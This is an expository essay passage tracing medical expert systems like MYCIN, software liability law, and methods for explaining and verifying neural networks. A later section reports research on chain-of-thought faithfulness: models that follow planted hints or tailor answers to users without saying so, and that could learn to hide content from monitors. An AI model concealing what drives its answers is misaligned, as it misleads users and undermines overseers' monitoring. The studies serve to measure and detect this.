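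If the digitalis program were exempt from device regulation, the patient could still sue its seller. The exemption might weaken the physician's position in a lawsuit, because it presupposes that she did not rely primarily on the program.

### The European directive

European Union legislation has settled much of the dispute over products and services. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the old rules continue to apply to earlier products. The original text gave the date as 9 December, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it, so a program that goes on sale on 9 December falls under the new rules.

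Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the directive treats software as a product however it is supplied, including over the internet, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The directive excludes bare source code, e-books and other mere information, as well as free software supplied outside commercial activity. Mortimer's distinction between ready-made and tailored programs therefore matters much less in Europe. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written for life sciences companies, confirms that the directive covers software used in diagnosis and treatment, but not services in general.

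The digitalis patient would have to prove that the program was defective and that the defect caused his injury. He would not have to prove that anyone was at fault, as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains. If he presented enough evidence to make his claim plausible, a court could order the company to disclose relevant documents. If the company failed to disclose them, the court could presume that the program was defective unless the company proved otherwise. These rules address the difficulty that most worried American writers of the 1980s, that a patient cannot look inside the program. The company would also be responsible for defects that arise after the sale if they come from its updates or its failure to provide a necessary safety update.

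The patient still has to establish what counts as a defect. Under the directive, a product is generally defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A program that halves the dose for everyone except patients with poor kidneys plainly fails that test. It is less clear how courts will treat a program that recommends one of two drugs when specialists disagree about which is better, or a program that errs less often than the physicians who use it.

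The directive's effect also depends on national legislation, since each member state must write it into its own law by 9 December 2026. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in October that Germany had taken significant steps while Spain was at an early stage. At the start of December, Matheson found that Ireland had not published a draft law. In the United Kingdom, which is outside the EU, the Law Commission proposed on 8 October 2026 that strict product liability should cover software and AI systems. It expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and the government will then decide whether to change the law.

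## Why medical systems stayed out of clinics and how far the assurance work was forgotten

In 1979 MYCIN chose drugs for ten meningitis patients about as well as Stanford's specialists did, yet no hospital ever used it in routine care. Fear of liability is a popular explanation, but the people who decided not to put MYCIN on the wards gave other reasons, although lawyers were asking who would pay for any harm it did.

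### Why Stanford never tried MYCIN on the wards

MYCIN was fully operational by 1978, and a clinical test would have taken relatively little extra work. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter of the project's history, the group did not run one because they expected physicians to reject the program for "mundane reasons" unrelated to the quality of its advice.

A physician who wanted advice from MYCIN had to find a free terminal, log on, and type answers to 50 or 60 questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results that other computers at Stanford already held. MYCIN ran on SUMEX, a shared research computer, and when the machine was busy, the pauses between questions could stretch a consultation to half an hour or an hour. The MYCIN group considered connecting SUMEX to the laboratory's machines, but they lacked the resources and doubted that a research computer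 could serve physicians reliably. Giving MYCIN its own computer would have required an expensive machine or a rewrite in another language, and the group had just seen how much work it took to translate one part of DENDRAL.

Backward chaining made WHY easy to answer, but it also made consultations tedious and caused some of the irritation. The group had chosen it largely because a program that controls the conversation has to interpret only answers of one or two words. Physicians therefore had to wait for MYCIN to ask before they could give it a crucial fact. Alain Bonnet, a visiting researcher from France, built a program called BAOBAB that let the user describe the patient at the start, but it never worked well enough to become part of MYCIN.

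The group also doubted that physicians felt they needed help. Roberts and Visconti's panel had judged most antibiotic treatment in one hospital irrational, but most physicians seemed satisfied with their own choices. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the history, describes the group's early belief in the "better mousetrap" theory, that others would take up any program that solved an important problem well. The group later called this belief naive. It had also designed mainly for physicians outside universities, whom its members did not meet every day.

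MYCIN also stayed out of clinics for reasons unrelated to its users. Axline and Yu, who had supplied much of the medical knowledge, were leaving Stanford. Agencies interested in medicine wanted a finished product, while others would fund only research on artificial intelligence. After the first three years of support from the National Institutes of Health, only the funding for artificial intelligence research continued. The researchers had also lost enthusiasm for a clinical trial and wanted to correct MYCIN's technical weaknesses in a new system. They stopped developing MYCIN in late 1978. Over the next five years, new antibiotics changed the treatment of several common infections and left its rules out of date. A hospital that had adopted MYCIN would have needed a specialist to keep revising them.

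MYCIN's builders made the decision to stop, so their account is direct evidence of why. Their claim that physicians would have rejected the program is only a prediction, because they never tried it in a clinic. They also had some interest in blaming the terminal rather than the program's advice. MYCIN had missed their original target of majority approval in 90% of cases, and a clinical trial might have revealed errors in its medical advice as well as impatient users.

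### Fear of lawsuits

*Major Lessons from This Work* says that a physician who prescribes a drug without understanding the alternatives may be legally negligent, so she will not trust a program that cannot explain its reasoning. The builders treated liability as a reason to provide explanations, and they do not list it among their reasons for abandoning the clinical trial.

ONCOCIN came from the same Stanford group as MYCIN. Physicians began using it in the university's oncology clinic in May 1981, on patients whom a wrong dose of chemotherapy could kill. If fear of lawsuits had been enough to keep MYCIN off the wards, it should have kept ONCOCIN out of the clinic too.

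The group studied how information moved through the clinic before designing ONCOCIN. Oncologists already filled in a flow sheet, a form that recorded each visit, so the program displayed the same form on a screen. Completing it took 5 to 7 minutes and replaced filling it in by hand. The physician used a small keypad with its numbers arranged as on a push-button telephone, and could enter most items in any order or leave them blank. A separate part of the program worked out the treatment while she typed, so she seldom had to wait.

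Physicians still disliked being interrupted for extra information and having to justify small changes in dose, which might only reflect the size of the available pills. The group moved the extra questions to a later part of the form and let physicians skip them. Oncologists on the team then set a range for each drug within which physicians could change the dose without justifying it. The group accepted less information about disagreements with the program in return for physicians' cooperation. When the group added a printed progress note, which saved physicians from dictating one, the system immediately became more attractive.

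The comparison with MYCIN is imperfect. ONCOCIN's advice came largely from written protocols, which would be easier to defend in court than a specialist's personal rules, and the training sessions stressed that the physician made the final decision. It was also still used for only a small number of patients and protocols. Even so, the group had changed many consultation features that they blamed for MYCIN's difficulties, and physicians used the new system.

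Other medical programs also reached users under American liability law. For *Evaluation of user acceptance of a clinical expert system* (1994), Gardner and Lundsgaarde sent questionnaires to 360 physicians and 960 nurses at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City about HELP, a clinical information system used there. Any physician could buy the four commercial diagnostic programs that Berner and colleagues tested.

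O'Keefe and O'Leary nevertheless reported that worries about liability had hampered the introduction of medical and tax systems. They may be right about companies, since a company selling thousands of copies of a program faced a different choice from a university group giving an experimental one to its own physicians. A firm that abandons a product on its lawyers' advice seldom publishes the reason, so the research literature would rarely record such decisions.

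Surveys of physicians do not settle the matter either. *Why doctors don't use computers* reports that physicians' attitudes significantly affected how much they used a hospital information system. The researchers asked about legal and ethical problems, among other concerns, but the result is about attitudes in general. The threat of lawsuits could also make computers more attractive. Taylor (1990) gave an increasingly hostile malpractice climate as one reason that primary care physicians needed quick access to current knowledge. The evidence therefore does not support liability as the main reason MYCIN stayed out of clinics, although fear of liability may have discouraged commercial developers.

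### Other explanations from the period

In 1987 Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits, in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, asked why few if any programs were advising physicians, and blamed the programs without mentioning liability. They argued that a field such as internal medicine is too broad to capture in rules. Rules also interact in ways their authors do not foresee, so new knowledge can interfere with what a program already contains. Nearly all the successes of rule-based systems had come outside medicine, in narrow tasks where mistakes were tolerable. A hospital treating a seriously ill patient can tolerate fewer mistakes than a telephone company using a program to find faults on its lines.

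This explanation also accounts for the medical exceptions. Schwartz and colleagues name programs for interpreting lung-function tests and electrophoresis, a laboratory method that separates the proteins in a sample. Both tasks are narrow. PUFF, a lung program built with EMYCIN, took its data directly from the instruments, so nobody had to type them in. Its success therefore fits the reviewers' emphasis on narrow scope and the Stanford group's emphasis on convenience equally well.

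Another possible cause is that developers chose the wrong task. Wyatt (1999), in *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning*, argued that physicians seldom need help with diagnosis. When researchers gave physicians online access to the medical literature, 41% of their searches concerned the choice of therapy and only 6% concerned diagnosis. Wyatt also cited a review of 68 randomized trials of decision-support systems, in which advice on therapy or prevention improved clinical practice in 33 of 45 trials and diagnostic advice did so in one of five. Five trials are too few to dismiss diagnostic programs, but they suggest that INTERNIST-1's successors took on a difficult task. The argument applies less well to MYCIN, which identified organisms in order to choose drugs.

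A program can also give sound advice but do little to improve care, if the main problem is one that advice cannot solve. Wyatt describes ACORN, an expert system for patients who arrived at an emergency department with chest pain. In its field trial, ACORN hardly improved their care, because delays came largely from a shortage of beds in the cardiac unit.

By the 1990s, these reviewers largely agreed that AI had had little effect on medical practice. Coiera (1996), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, judged that the field had failed if success meant changing medical practice, and observed that much recent work had focused on the field's own concerns. *Diagnostic Support* (1999) reports that no large diagnostic expert system was widely used in internal medicine, although several were commercially available.

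Later surveys cannot explain why physicians rejected programs in 1980, but they show that inconvenience remained a problem. In *Exposure to and experiences with a computerized decision support intervention*, 80% of 112 general practitioners thought decision support systems were useful sources of advice, but 60% found them difficult to fit into daily practice. In *Expectation of clinical decision support systems*, 39 of 48 kidney specialists rarely or never used them. The most common reason, given by 19 of the 44 who answered the question, was not knowing about the systems. Only one complained of incomprehensible advice. This is weak evidence against the need for explanation facilities, because someone who has never used a program cannot know whether its advice is comprehensible. It does suggest that other obstacles come first.

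Professional pride also seems to matter to some clinicians. *Major Lessons from This Work* observes that the consultation format put the physician in the awkward position of asking a machine for help. *Exploring the role of professional identity*, a review of research on decision support, found that 99 of its included studies reported human factors, such as clinicians' attitudes to the systems and trust in them. Seventeen studies related these factors to a perceived threat to professional identity, and six to a perceived strengthening of it.

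### Why research on explanation and verification declined

In the 2019 review that Clancey co-wrote, Mueller and colleagues describe an "Explainability Winter" from the early 1990s to the early 2010s. They connect it to the decline of expert systems and to general scepticism about whether artificial intelligence could produce useful tools. Their evidence includes a yearly count of the publications on explanation that they had identified. That count depends on what they searched for, and it might miss a study of how nurses understood a hospital alert.

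The review also shows that researchers kept studying explanation during the supposed winter. They worked on explanations for probabilistic reasoning, tutoring programs, and case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a new problem by adapting the solution to an old one. Mueller and colleagues note that this work often reached conclusions like those of the expert-system period. Research on explaining expert systems had declined much more than research on explanation as a whole.

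Verification was less established when it declined. Preece, Talbot and Vignollet reported in 1997 that the checking tools were not widely used, so most builders had little to forget. *Major Lessons from This Work* had already concluded that checking the rules without running them was not enough where knowledge was a matter of judgment, and that running cases was the best test. The Stanford group relied partly on a "czar", one person responsible for keeping the rule base coherent. A builder with such a person and a set of test cases might not have felt the need for a checking tool.

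Falling commercial interest in expert systems probably contributed. Companies such as Lockheed, AT&T and Bell Canada had paid for much of the work on checkers, and they now had less reason to continue. Lockheed's EVA project ended in 1993, which fits this explanation. But EVA was also hard to move to other computers, and without a record of the companies' decisions it is difficult to separate the two causes.

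The methods' dependence on rules is a better-supported explanation, because it follows from how they work. Wyatt reports that builders became disillusioned with IF-THEN rules as large rule bases proved hard to maintain. Meanwhile, an algorithm published in 1988 made it practical to calculate exact probabilities in a network of connected causes and effects. Wyatt also credits the Leeds program for abdominal pain, which used a statistical approach, with halving serious errors and unnecessary operations in 12 hospitals, though its structured forms may explain some of the improvement.

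An anomaly checker can find few faults in a probability network. Suppose a disease in the network has three possible causes, each present or absent. The builder must fill in a table with the probability of the disease for each of the eight combinations. ONCOCIN's cytoxan table also had eight rows, but two had no rule and one had conflicting rules. Neither fault can occur in the network's table, because every row must have exactly one probability. Any of the eight probabilities may still be wrong, and comparing them with one another will seldom reveal the error. The checkers' methods were even less applicable to systems trained on data, which often had no rules written by people.

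The field's small size may also have contributed to the decline, though this is conjecture. A few groups produced many of the best-known checkers, so a handful of people changing jobs or subjects could have interrupted the work. If a specialist workshop then stopped meeting, the decline could as easily have caused that as resulted from it.

### How much later researchers overlooked

Mueller and colleagues predicted that builders of explainable systems for learned models would have to relearn many of the lessons of the 1970s and 1980s. They pointed out that earlier systems generally ignored what the user already knew and wanted to find out, and warned against repeating the mistake. They also cited Sheh and Monteath's 2018 complaint that recent researchers had largely forgotten explanations of how a system works and were instead presenting the features behind a single classification, for example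 by highlighting part of an image.

These are informed judgments by people who knew the older literature, but they do not measure how many researchers had overlooked it. A citation study could do that by sampling recent papers on explanation and counting those that cite the work on MYCIN or XPLAIN. The test would be imperfect, since an author can cite MYCIN in an introduction without using anything its builders learned.

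Some evidence also suggests that the early work was not completely forgotten. Mueller and colleagues' review for the explainable AI programme of DARPA, the American military's research agency, has a long historical chapter on expert systems and tutoring programs. The review added nearly 200 references to a version from February 2018. Anyone in the programme could learn from it what Clancey and Swartout had found. The lessons had also lasted in medical computing. Wyatt wrote in 1999 that MYCIN's rule traces were inadequate for most purposes except debugging, and he gave the same reason as Clancey, that the rules mixed different kinds of knowledge.

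The review covers explanation, so it doesn't show whether later researchers remembered the work on anomalies. The best evidence on that question comes from fields where people still write rules.

### Where the methods survived

Hospitals kept using rules after most of the large diagnostic programs had disappointed their builders. ElectronicHealthcare's *Beware Clinical Decision Support* (2003) describes the most respected systems as home-grown ones at the Regenstrief Institute in Indianapolis, Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, and LDS Hospital. Each took years or even decades to develop. LDS Hospital set a condition for clinicians who overrode its system, and used the overrides to refine its rules. ONCOCIN's builders had recorded physicians' changes in much the same way.

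Many hospitals bought systems instead, and some vendors supplied only a framework, leaving hospital staff to write the rules and check that they appeared at the right moments. These hospitals took on the verification and validation that MYCIN's builders had done themselves, often without a research group.

These systems avoided some of the difficulties of a consultation. An alert appears when the patient's record meets a condition, so the physician does not have to ask for advice or type in the findings. Schwartz and colleagues had noted that it is far easier for a program to examine a physician's plan than to create one. Alerts are also easier to explain. If an alert warns that a dose of digitalis is high for a patient with poor kidney function, it can include the whole rule in a sentence, so the physician has no chain of reasoning to trace. But alerts have not solved the problem of acceptance.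 Khairat, Marc and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons For Physicians Not Adopting Clinical Decision Support Systems*, write that decision support has reduced medical errors and improved patients' outcomes but has fallen short of its potential, possibly because of users' reluctance.

Clinical guidelines suit the old checking methods particularly well. Wyatt recommended that builders model guidelines instead of reproducing how physicians think, because the people who write a guideline have already simplified the problem and decided what should happen. By 1998 researchers had published a common format for representing guidelines in a computer. ONCOCIN's checker had already found gaps and conflicts in rules drawn from written protocols. A guideline for treating high blood pressure could have the same faults, such as two different doses for one kind of patient or none for another. A checker can find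 these faults, and the people who wrote the guideline can decide what it should recommend.

Business rules offer a similar advantage. When a bank discovers that its loan rules do not cover self-employed students, it can decide on a policy and add it, without having to discover a medical fact. Progress's Completeness Checker finds such gaps for its customers, as the ONCOCIN checker did for oncologists. Progress may not have taken the method from Stanford, because programmers were using decision tables before anyone built an expert system.

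## Explaining models that have no rules to trace

MYCIN could show a physician Rule 009 in English because its engine ran the same rule in LISP. A neural network, the kind of learned model behind most current AI systems, has no such rules. It turns a patient's findings into numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, passes each sum through a simple function, and repeats this through many layers until it has a score for each possible diagnosis. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs fit the training examples. Small language models have several billion weights, and some large ones have more than a trillion.

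A programmer could still make a model without rules record every step, as Davis did with MYCIN's engine. The record would be faithful but useless to a physician, because no single multiplication corresponds to a fact such as a negative Gram stain. Davis could explain MYCIN's reasoning one rule at a time because specialists had already divided their knowledge into rules.

Mueller and colleagues contrast neural networks with logistic regression, which adds up weighted scores for a few named inputs. An executive can understand such a model and defend it to shareholders or regulators. Mueller and colleagues also cite Ed Felten's point that complexity is only one obstacle to explanation. A company may keep its algorithm secret, or people may understand a decision and still want to know whether it was fair. Explaining a network's arithmetic better would not help with either problem.

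### Influence scores and imitation models

One substitute for a trace is to score each input by how much it changed the answer. SHAP, a widely used method, adds the inputs in different orders, measures how much the model's output changes with each addition, and averages the changes for each input. The scores resemble a HOW answer in which MYCIN listed rules by number and strength without printing their text.

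The scores, like that answer, leave out how the inputs combine. Suppose one model outputs 1, a warning of digitalis poisoning, if a patient has both poor kidney function and low potassium, and 0 otherwise. A second model adds .5 for each condition. For a patient with both, SHAP gives each condition a score of .5 under either model. If the physician corrects the potassium, the first model's output drops to 0 and the second's only to .5. A printed rule would have shown her which to expect.

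Another method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum that imitates the model's answers on those copies. A builder can also imitate the whole model, for example by training a short decision tree on its answers. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (Chari, Gruen and colleagues, 2020) suggests using a simplified stand-in of this kind when people cannot interpret the model itself.

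A model built to imitate another resembles Wick and Thompson's reconstructive explainer, a second system that may reach the same conclusion by another path. The builder can at least measure how often the imitation agrees with the original. But two models can agree on every test case and rely on different inputs, so agreement is weak evidence that the imitation gives the right reasons.

### Models built to be readable

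In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can read instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact. If a second model is built to explain the original by imitating it, and agrees with it 90% of the time, it is wrong about the original 10% of the time. If it always agreed, nobody would need the original. Rudin also disputed the assumption that readable models are less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful items such as age or laboratory results, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. One of her examples is a short list of rules that uses only age, sex and past offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used.

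A case from the 1990s, which Rich Caruana and colleagues recounted in 2015, supports her. Researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and neural networks were the most accurate. A program that learned IF-THEN rules from the same data produced a rule that asthma lowered the risk. The pattern was real, because the hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. Using the pattern to decide who could go home would have been dangerous. The researchers could see the bad rule but could not tell what else the network had learned, so they recommended a less accurate model that they could understand.

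A readable learned model is the closest modern equivalent of a rule base, but no one wrote its rules. The asthma rule had no support knowledge, so people who knew how hospitals treated asthma had to explain it. They could see the mistake because the model was readable, but readability would not have helped a reader without that knowledge.

Rudin's claim about accuracy is most convincing for data that people have already organized into named items. In a scan the inputs are pixels, and a short list of rules about pixels would mean little to a radiologist. Some readable image models instead compare parts of a picture with parts of training images. Nicolson and colleagues' ultrasound study tested explanations of this kind and found no significant benefit beyond that of the model's predictions.

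### Looking inside the network

Other researchers try to find out which patterns of activity inside a network correspond to which concepts. They may then alter a pattern to see whether the output changes as expected. One of their tools, the logit lens, converts the numbers in a middle layer of a language model into the words the model would be most likely to output if it stopped there.

Identifying the concepts inside a network resembles writing MYCIN's templates, except that MYCIN's programmers had a complete list of the functions to translate, while a researcher studying a network must discover its concepts after training. Altering a pattern in the network provides good evidence about that pattern because it tests cause and effect directly. But the network's answer may also depend on patterns that nobody has found, and a partial account of its internals cannot rule them out.

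### Testing reasoning text with hints

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It reads much like a MYCIN trace. The model produces the text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on what came before, so the text can be part of the computation that leads to the answer. However, it does not include the calculations that produce each piece.

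*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists three ways a model's chain of thought can be unfaithful. The prompt may already determine the answer, so the text only justifies it. The model may need the extra computation that comes with writing the text, even though the words do not describe that computation. The exact wording may carry information that a human reader cannot see. Each fault needs its own test. To test for the third, researchers reword the text without changing its apparent meaning and check whether performance drops.

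The most common test looks for the first fault by planting a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied it to 12 open-weight reasoning models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Keep the case only if the answer changes to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning text acknowledges the hint.

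Young used 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The five text hints changed the answer to the hinted option in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's size had little to do with its rate.

Young based his hints on those of Chen and colleagues, who reported much lower rates in 2025, 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. Among the possible reasons he gives for the difference are that his hints were blunter, that the model may have changed, and that his judge may have accepted a broader range of acknowledgments.

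The choice of judge strongly affects the measured rate. Young's main judge, another language model, decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second procedure, which accepted any text containing certain keywords and sent the rest to a panel of three models, gave an overall rate of 82.6% on the same cases.

| What the hint claims about the wrong option | Acknowledged, main judge | Acknowledged, second procedure |
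|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is correct | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag marks it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorized access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) traces most of the gap for the professor hint to 883 texts that the second procedure accepted and the main judge rejected. Only two texts were accepted by the main judge and rejected by the second procedure. The 883 texts mentioned the professor, but the judge did not classify their reasoning as relying on him. A physician who reads that a colleague suggested a diagnosis, followed by independent arguments for it, could easily miss that the suggestion determined the conclusion.

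MYCIN's record of a consultation showed this kind of influence automatically. For example, its account of the evidence for *E. coli* included the physician's own earlier guess, without needing a step to decide whether the guess was worth mentioning.

A test of a model's full reasoning text can also exaggerate how much users learn, because many products show them only the answer or a summary of the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the reasoning text with the final answer in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the result. The reasoning text alone mentioned the hint in 55.4% of these cases, and the answer alone mentioned it in 0.5%.

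Exam questions with planted hints also differ from ordinary work, in which a model may read emails or notes to find out what its user wants. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of the user's view. The evidence was either a summary of that view or raw material from which the model had to infer it. It appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool, such as a search of the user's email.

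Between 43% and 58% of the answers followed the user's view, depending on the condition. Gema and colleagues counted how often the reasoning text included a decision to tailor the answer. For all 15 models, it did so less often when the evidence came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and less often when the model had to infer the view. The gap between the tool and the user's message ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. A second judge gave different absolute rates but found the same patterns, so the comparisons are more reliable than any single figure.

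Telling the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source did not reliably help. The gap in openness between evidence from the user's message and evidence from a tool narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the text became less open about evidence in the user's message.

These experiments used open-weight models, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also reported in 2026 that the reasoning text of their newest models had become less reliable for monitoring. According to Davies and Bearman, no leading developer publishes results from a full set of faithfulness tests.

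### What a missing hint proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. A network's computation is spread over many weights, so any readable account must leave something out. In their experiments on three small models, the hint test labelled at least 80% of the reasoning texts unfaithful. Among other tests, they then replaced each of these texts with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. In many settings the answer changed for more than 20% of the texts, and in one setting for 60%, so the texts whose removal changed the answer had contributed to it.

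They also sampled many texts for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 texts from gemma-3-4b mentioned it was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that the model had left the hint out for brevity. This is weak evidence of openness, because a user normally reads only one text, and a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its texts would mention it in at least one of 16 about 89% of the time if the texts were independent. Extra samples made little difference for hints in data tags or visual marks.

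The objection does show that a model's failure to mention a hint does not prove it invented its stated reasoning. The hint may lead the model to write arguments for option B, which may then produce the answer B. In that case, the text accurately describes the later steps but omits what started them. Whether the omission matters depends on the reader's purpose. If a referral letter contains a wrong diagnosis and the model adopts it, a text that cites only the laboratory results will mislead the physician about how much independent support the diagnosis has.

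The hint test has another weakness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers to identical inputs. The test may therefore count a change the hint didn't cause as an unacknowledged effect of the hint. Repeating each question several times, with and without the hint, would show how often this happens.

### Explanations that predict the next answer

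Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose a test that needs no trick. If an explanation gives a model's real criteria, a reader should be able to use it to predict the model's answers on similar cases. Suppose a model decides that a man in his forties with chest pain has no heart disease, and explains why. Another model, the predictor, is given the decision and predicts the first model's answer for a similar but older patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

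The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it gains 9 of the 30 possible percentage points and scores 30%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations gave some information about how it decided.

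In the same experiment, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. A user could not have known from the first explanation that GPT-5.2 would not follow the principle in the second case.

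This test and the hint test can give conflicting results for the same model, because an explanation may describe the usual criteria well but omit an unusual influence. A hospital choosing a model would want both results and the rate of highly misleading explanations, which may not show in an average score.

### Reconstruction by design and by accident

A language model's reasoning text resembles reconstructive explanation, since both can give a sound argument that differs from the path the program took. But Wick and Thompson departed from that path on purpose, and an engineer could still inspect the original rules. With a language model, nobody decides how far the text should depart from the computation, and there is no readable version of the computation to compare it with.

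The analogy also fails in the other direction, because reasoning text sometimes helps to produce the answer, as the test with the three dots shows. A reconstruction written afterwards cannot do that. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations predicted its behaviour better than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were more capable. One would expect explanations reconstructed from outside to predict less well.

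Training can make a model's written reasoning an even less accurate account of its computation. Davies and Bearman warn that penalizing particular content in a chain of thought may teach a model to leave out that content without changing its behaviour. Davis's objection to making MYCIN look better than it was applies equally to developers who would like to do the same with a model's reasoning.

### Which lessons carry over

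Clancey and Swartout's distinction between a trace and a justification is still useful, although the trace is now harder to get than the justification. MYCIN could show which rule it had used but seldom why the rule was right. A language model can readily generate the explanation that low potassium makes the heart more sensitive to digitalis, and the explanation may be correct. But this is support knowledge, which does not establish that potassium affected the recommended dose. A physician needs to know whether she is reading a justification for the dose or a trace of how the model reached it.

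The lesson that an explanation must fit the question also applies to models without rules. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) gives the example of asking why a car is red. A physics student wants to hear about wavelengths of light, while a friend of the owner may want to hear that the dealer had no other colour. Besold and Uckelman argue that a reason counts as an explanation only if it is relevant to the purpose of the question and helps the listener act in a more informed way. It need not be strictly true, as long as it approximates the truth. An approximation suits a patient who wants a simple account of a diagnosis, but it is risky for an engineer looking for a fault, because it may leave out the faulty part.

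Some questions about a learned model can be answered without an account of its reasoning. A physician who wants to know whether kidney function affected the dose can change that entry and run the case again, much as MYCIN's users could with the CHANGE command. The result is reliable evidence of how the model behaves on that patient, whatever explanation the model generates. It does not show why the model behaves that way or what it would do for a patient who differs in several respects.

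Other methods from the expert-system period do not carry over to neural networks. Swartout's XPLAIN generated its advisory program from stated principles and kept the reasons behind each step. Training a network adjusts its weights to fit examples, so there are no such reasons to keep. With TEIRESIAS, an expert who found a gap could add one rule and rerun the case. A network usually has no single rule to repair, even when a researcher finds the cause of an error, and retraining may change the answers to other cases.

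Defenders of learned models can argue, largely correctly, that an expert system's rule trace was faithful and readable only because people had already done the hard work of putting their knowledge into short rules in their own vocabulary. A faithful trace through thousands of rules with machine-made names would be no easier to read than a network's arithmetic.

MYCIN's trace also ended at a rule from a specialist, who might be unable to justify it, so part of the reasoning was as hard to inspect as a learned model's. But a patient's physician could read the rule and dispute it, and other specialists could say whether they would have written it. The reply explains why learned models lack such rules, though a physician deciding whether to follow a model's advice still has nothing equivalent to dispute.

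## Checking and testing models that have no rules to inspect

ONCOCIN's checker compared rules, which a neural network does not have. A network also cannot have the faults the checker looked for, because it computes exactly one set of outputs for any list of input numbers. It therefore never leaves a patient without a recommendation or recommends two conflicting doses. It can still be wrong about medicine, like the rule base that passed every check with its tetracycline rules reversed. To find such an error, someone has to state what the network should do and check it against that statement.

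### Proving that an output stays within bounds

Formal verification of neural networks does this check by proof. A person specifies a region of inputs and a set of unacceptable outputs, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that no input in the region produces an unacceptable output. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) sets out the problem in this form. For a network that recommends digitalis doses, the region might be all patients with poor kidney function, whatever their age, weight and potassium level, and the unacceptable outputs might be all doses above 0.125 milligrams. A successful proof covers every patient in the region, including those the network was never tested on.

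A small made-up network illustrates the method. It has two inputs, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1. Its middle layer has two units, which compute *a* − *b* and *b* − *a* and replace any negative result with 0. The output is the sum of the two units. The requirement is that the output never exceeds 1.5.

1. The verifier works out the range of each unit. Since *a* − *b* lies between −1 and 1, the first unit lies between 0 and 1, and so does the second.
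2. It adds the ranges and finds that the output is at most 2. This does not prove the requirement, because the calculation allows both units to reach 1 at once, which cannot happen.
3. It splits the problem. If *a* is at least as large as *b*, the second unit is 0 and the output is at most 1. If *a* is smaller, the first unit is 0 and the output is again at most 1. Every input falls under one of these cases, so the requirement holds.

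If the limit had been 0.9, the verifier could have disproved the requirement with the counterexample *a* = 1, *b* = 0, where the output is 1.

Each unit that the verifier splits can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 such units could have 2<sup>300</sup> cases, about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network. KB-Reducer had a similar worst case but still handled real rule bases, and verifiers handle many real networks because good bounds make most splits unnecessary. Verifiers for large networks are usually incomplete. Their proofs are meant to be valid, but they may fail to prove something true, as a verifier would if it stopped at step 2.

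### The networks that verifiers can handle

Researchers compare verifiers in a yearly competition. Eight teams entered in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Eleven entered in 2026, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The table gives some of those results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN.

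| Network | Requirement | Checks | Proved | Disproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance: 45 networks of 300 neurons | Ten safety properties | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Sentence filters: 128 hidden units | Same class throughout a region around a sentence | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
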